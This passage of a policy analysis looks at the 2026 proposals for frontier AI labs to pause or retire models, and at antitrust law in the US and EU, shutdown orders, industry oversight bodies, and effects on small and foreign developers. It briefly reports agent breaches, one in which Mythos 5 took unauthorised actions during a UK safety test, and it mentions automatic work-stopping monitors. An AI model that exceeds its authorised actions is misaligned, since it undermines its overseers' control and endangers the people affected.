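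These statements were about how fast to build new models, and none was a promise to take a product off the market. A company can slow its research while selling everything it already has.

### What the companies did

Five days after its June essay, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) cites the launch as evidence that leading firms won't slow down voluntarily, and notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock-market listing three days before the essay. The launch didn't break Anthropic's offer, since no rival had paused, but a company gives up very little by making an offer whose condition nobody is close to meeting.

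The summer's agent breaches had more effect. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic then disclosed a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models. The pause followed two incidents, and in one of them Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both companies also built systems that can stop a model's work automatically. OpenAI's does so if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes.

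These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the two-company example, in which no company ever stops alone. But the companies had seen their own models misbehave, so stopping reduced a danger they had created and might have to pay for. The pauses were also short, and both companies kept selling their existing models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

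OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved in the breach, and cut off its researchers' access to it. This was the closest thing to a voluntary retirement for safety reasons in the episode, but OpenAI had never planned to sell the model, so it lost no customers.

The September statements included one concrete commitment, a promise by Anthropic and OpenAI to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic announced its arrangement in October and OpenAI in November. Such access could raise q considerably if the evaluators had a duty to report violations, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to stop. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

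### When an agreement to stop is illegal

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they want triple damages and an order to end the agreement. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged slowdown could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' public statements, and do not allege that the executives' safety concerns are fake.

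The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. US law doesn't forbid companies from reaching the same conclusion separately, or from praising a rival's essay. "We need to pace the frontier" specifies no amount, date or product, so it is hard to read as an agreement. Lehane's confirmation of private work between the companies is more useful to the plaintiffs, depending on what the companies discussed.

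An explicit agreement to withdraw products would be much riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a coordinated pause has the form of such an agreement. Even a court that did weigh the benefits might not accept safety as one of them. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

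The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but high if they sign a contract with each other. Felstead considers it more defensible for each company to hire the same auditor separately, though one company's failed test would still limit another's output. Notification, inspection and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

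A law requiring each developer to retire its systems would remove most of the antitrust problem, because obeying a legal command isn't a conspiracy. Developers can also lobby together for such a law, since the Supreme Court has protected joint petitioning of the government since 1961. But they can't rely on an official's encouragement for protection. In 1940 the Court held that officials' tacit approval of price-fixing gave oil companies no immunity. If the White House asked several developers to withdraw their models, each could comply on its own, but the request would not protect an agreement among them about how to do it.

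State politicians can't easily protect the labs from antitrust law either. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), from five state legislators, urged the labs to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. But federal antitrust law gives way to state policy only if the state has clearly adopted the policy and actively supervises the companies, and a joint statement meets neither condition.

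Developers that agree on a shutdown rule can already get some protection from antitrust law. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to sue, though its letter wouldn't stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can also sponsor a voluntary agreement that gives competitors a defence against antitrust claims, if the Attorney General first finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. It did this for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Using the Act to withdraw products instead of supplying them would stretch its purpose, but the process would at least involve officials. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests. Sharing test results is much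 easier to justify under antitrust law than agreeing to stop sales.

The companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. A broad exemption would be a bad idea even if the companies were sincere, because they could use it to agree on prices or to delay a product that threatened them all. An exemption limited to carrying out a published shutdown order, with an official present at every meeting, would be enough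 to retire AI systems.

### How EU law differs

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, because EU competition law applies to agreements that affect the EU market, even if the companies make them elsewhere.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals agree to withdraw products | Usually illegal automatically | Usually a serious restriction, but companies can try to justify it |
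| Advance clearance | Letters on enforcers' intentions; agreements under the Defense Production Act | No individual exemptions since 2004; non-binding guidance on new questions |
| The law requires the withdrawal | No conspiracy | Outside the ban if companies have no choice |
| Main financial risk | Triple damages | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, plus damages |

To justify an agreement in the EU, companies have to show that it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are necessary, and that real competition remains. Two cases show how this might apply to AI. In 2000, the European Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least energy-efficient models. Buyers would save on electricity, and manufacturers could still compete on price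 and in other ways. In 2021, however, the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. (Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel.)

An agreement to retire a particular dangerous model looks more like the washing-machine agreement, especially if safer models stay on sale. A general agreement to develop AI more slowly looks more like the diesel case, since EU law names limits on technical development as a restriction of competition. The washing-machine makers also got a formal exemption before they went ahead, which AI companies can't get today. Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the EU abolished these exemptions in 2004, and that its only newer safe harbour for standards among competitors covers sustainability. AI developers would have to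 judge for themselves whether their agreement was legal and hope that regulators and courts agreed. A binding withdrawal decision from the Commission, addressed to each provider, would be much safer for them.

### Ways to treat rivals alike

A rule based on capability covers any model that passes a specified test, whoever made it. For example, the law might require suspension of any model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without help and whose safeguards testers can bypass within a week. Such a rule would have addressed the complaint in June that rivals' models stayed on sale after reproducing Amazon's results. Officials would have had to publish the threshold and show which models exceeded it.

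Capability rules can still single out a company if regulators set the threshold so that only one model exceeds it. Regulators should therefore choose the test before they know which models will fail it, and let an independent body run it on all the leading models at once. Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds suggests that some tests won't give a clear answer. In those cases, briefly suspending every model in the uncertain range would be fairer than letting officials pick one to suspend.

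Simultaneous shutdown orders would address each developer's fear of going first. The authority would give every developer the same deadline, and inspectors would tell all of them when each had stopped. No company would have to spend a week with a payoff of −4 while its rival got 8. Appeals would need to go to one court, as under the House kill-switch bill. Otherwise, a more sympathetic judge could let one developer continue while the others waited and lost customers.

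Shutting down several leading models at once also removes the backups. A hospital that arranged a fallback from another company could lose both models at the same time. The authority should check beforehand that a safe older model can take over. If none can, and the danger is misuse, the authority might exempt critical users of one of the models.

An industry body could also set the rules and inspect its members, but it needs the support of a regulator with legal authority. The owners of American nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987, the federal regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's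 top executives left.

FINRA, the stockbrokers' body that Demis Hassabis has suggested as a model, has stronger backing. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join, and a federal agency approves its rules. An AI equivalent would need compulsory membership too, because the developer that worried the others would stay out of a voluntary one. The body could test models and recommend action, while a public authority issued the orders. This division would reduce the antitrust risk, because the companies would not be deciding among themselves whose product to withdraw.

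### Small companies and foreign rivals

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects that a few powerful labs in one country would be setting the rules for everyone. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thinks Amodei's proposals would end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. They have a point about who writes the rules. A capability threshold would mostly affect the largest companies at first, since they have the most capable models, but testing costs would burden newcomers far more. A $20 million testing programme would cost Anthropic less than three hours of its third-quarter revenue, while it would cost a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue a fifth of that revenue.

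A long freeze could hurt newcomers more than the cost of testing. Established companies would keep their customers, money and chips, while a start-up that was about to overtake them would lose its chance. If the rule covered only sales, established companies could also keep using their best models internally. To prevent this, a retirement rule should apply to internal use, expire unless the authority renews it, and let any developer resume as soon as its model passes the test. The public should pay for small developers' tests, and established companies shouldn't have a veto over the threshold.

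The objection about foreign rivals depends on how much a rule slows developers down. If every American developer stopped for two weeks while Chinese progress continued at the same speed, they would lose about 15% of their three-month lead over the best Chinese open-weight model. A year-long pause would leave them well behind. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. That is plausible for a modest slowdown but not for a long stop.

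Retiring one faulty model usually costs a developer less than either, because it can continue its research and sell a repaired successor. The same rule can apply to any foreign company that sells in the country, so a Chinese developer wouldn't gain American business customers by offering a hosted model with the same fault. It could still gain customers elsewhere, and attackers could still use its open weights.

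Anthropic also wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. That would protect the American lead during a slowdown, but it gives the Chinese government less reason to join one, since joining would mean agreeing to stay behind. If the danger is misuse, a country that can't persuade its rivals to join should therefore prefer short, narrow suspensions and use the time to strengthen its defences. If the danger is loss of control, it should retire the model even if nobody follows, because keeping a system it can't control would give it little advantage over its rivals.
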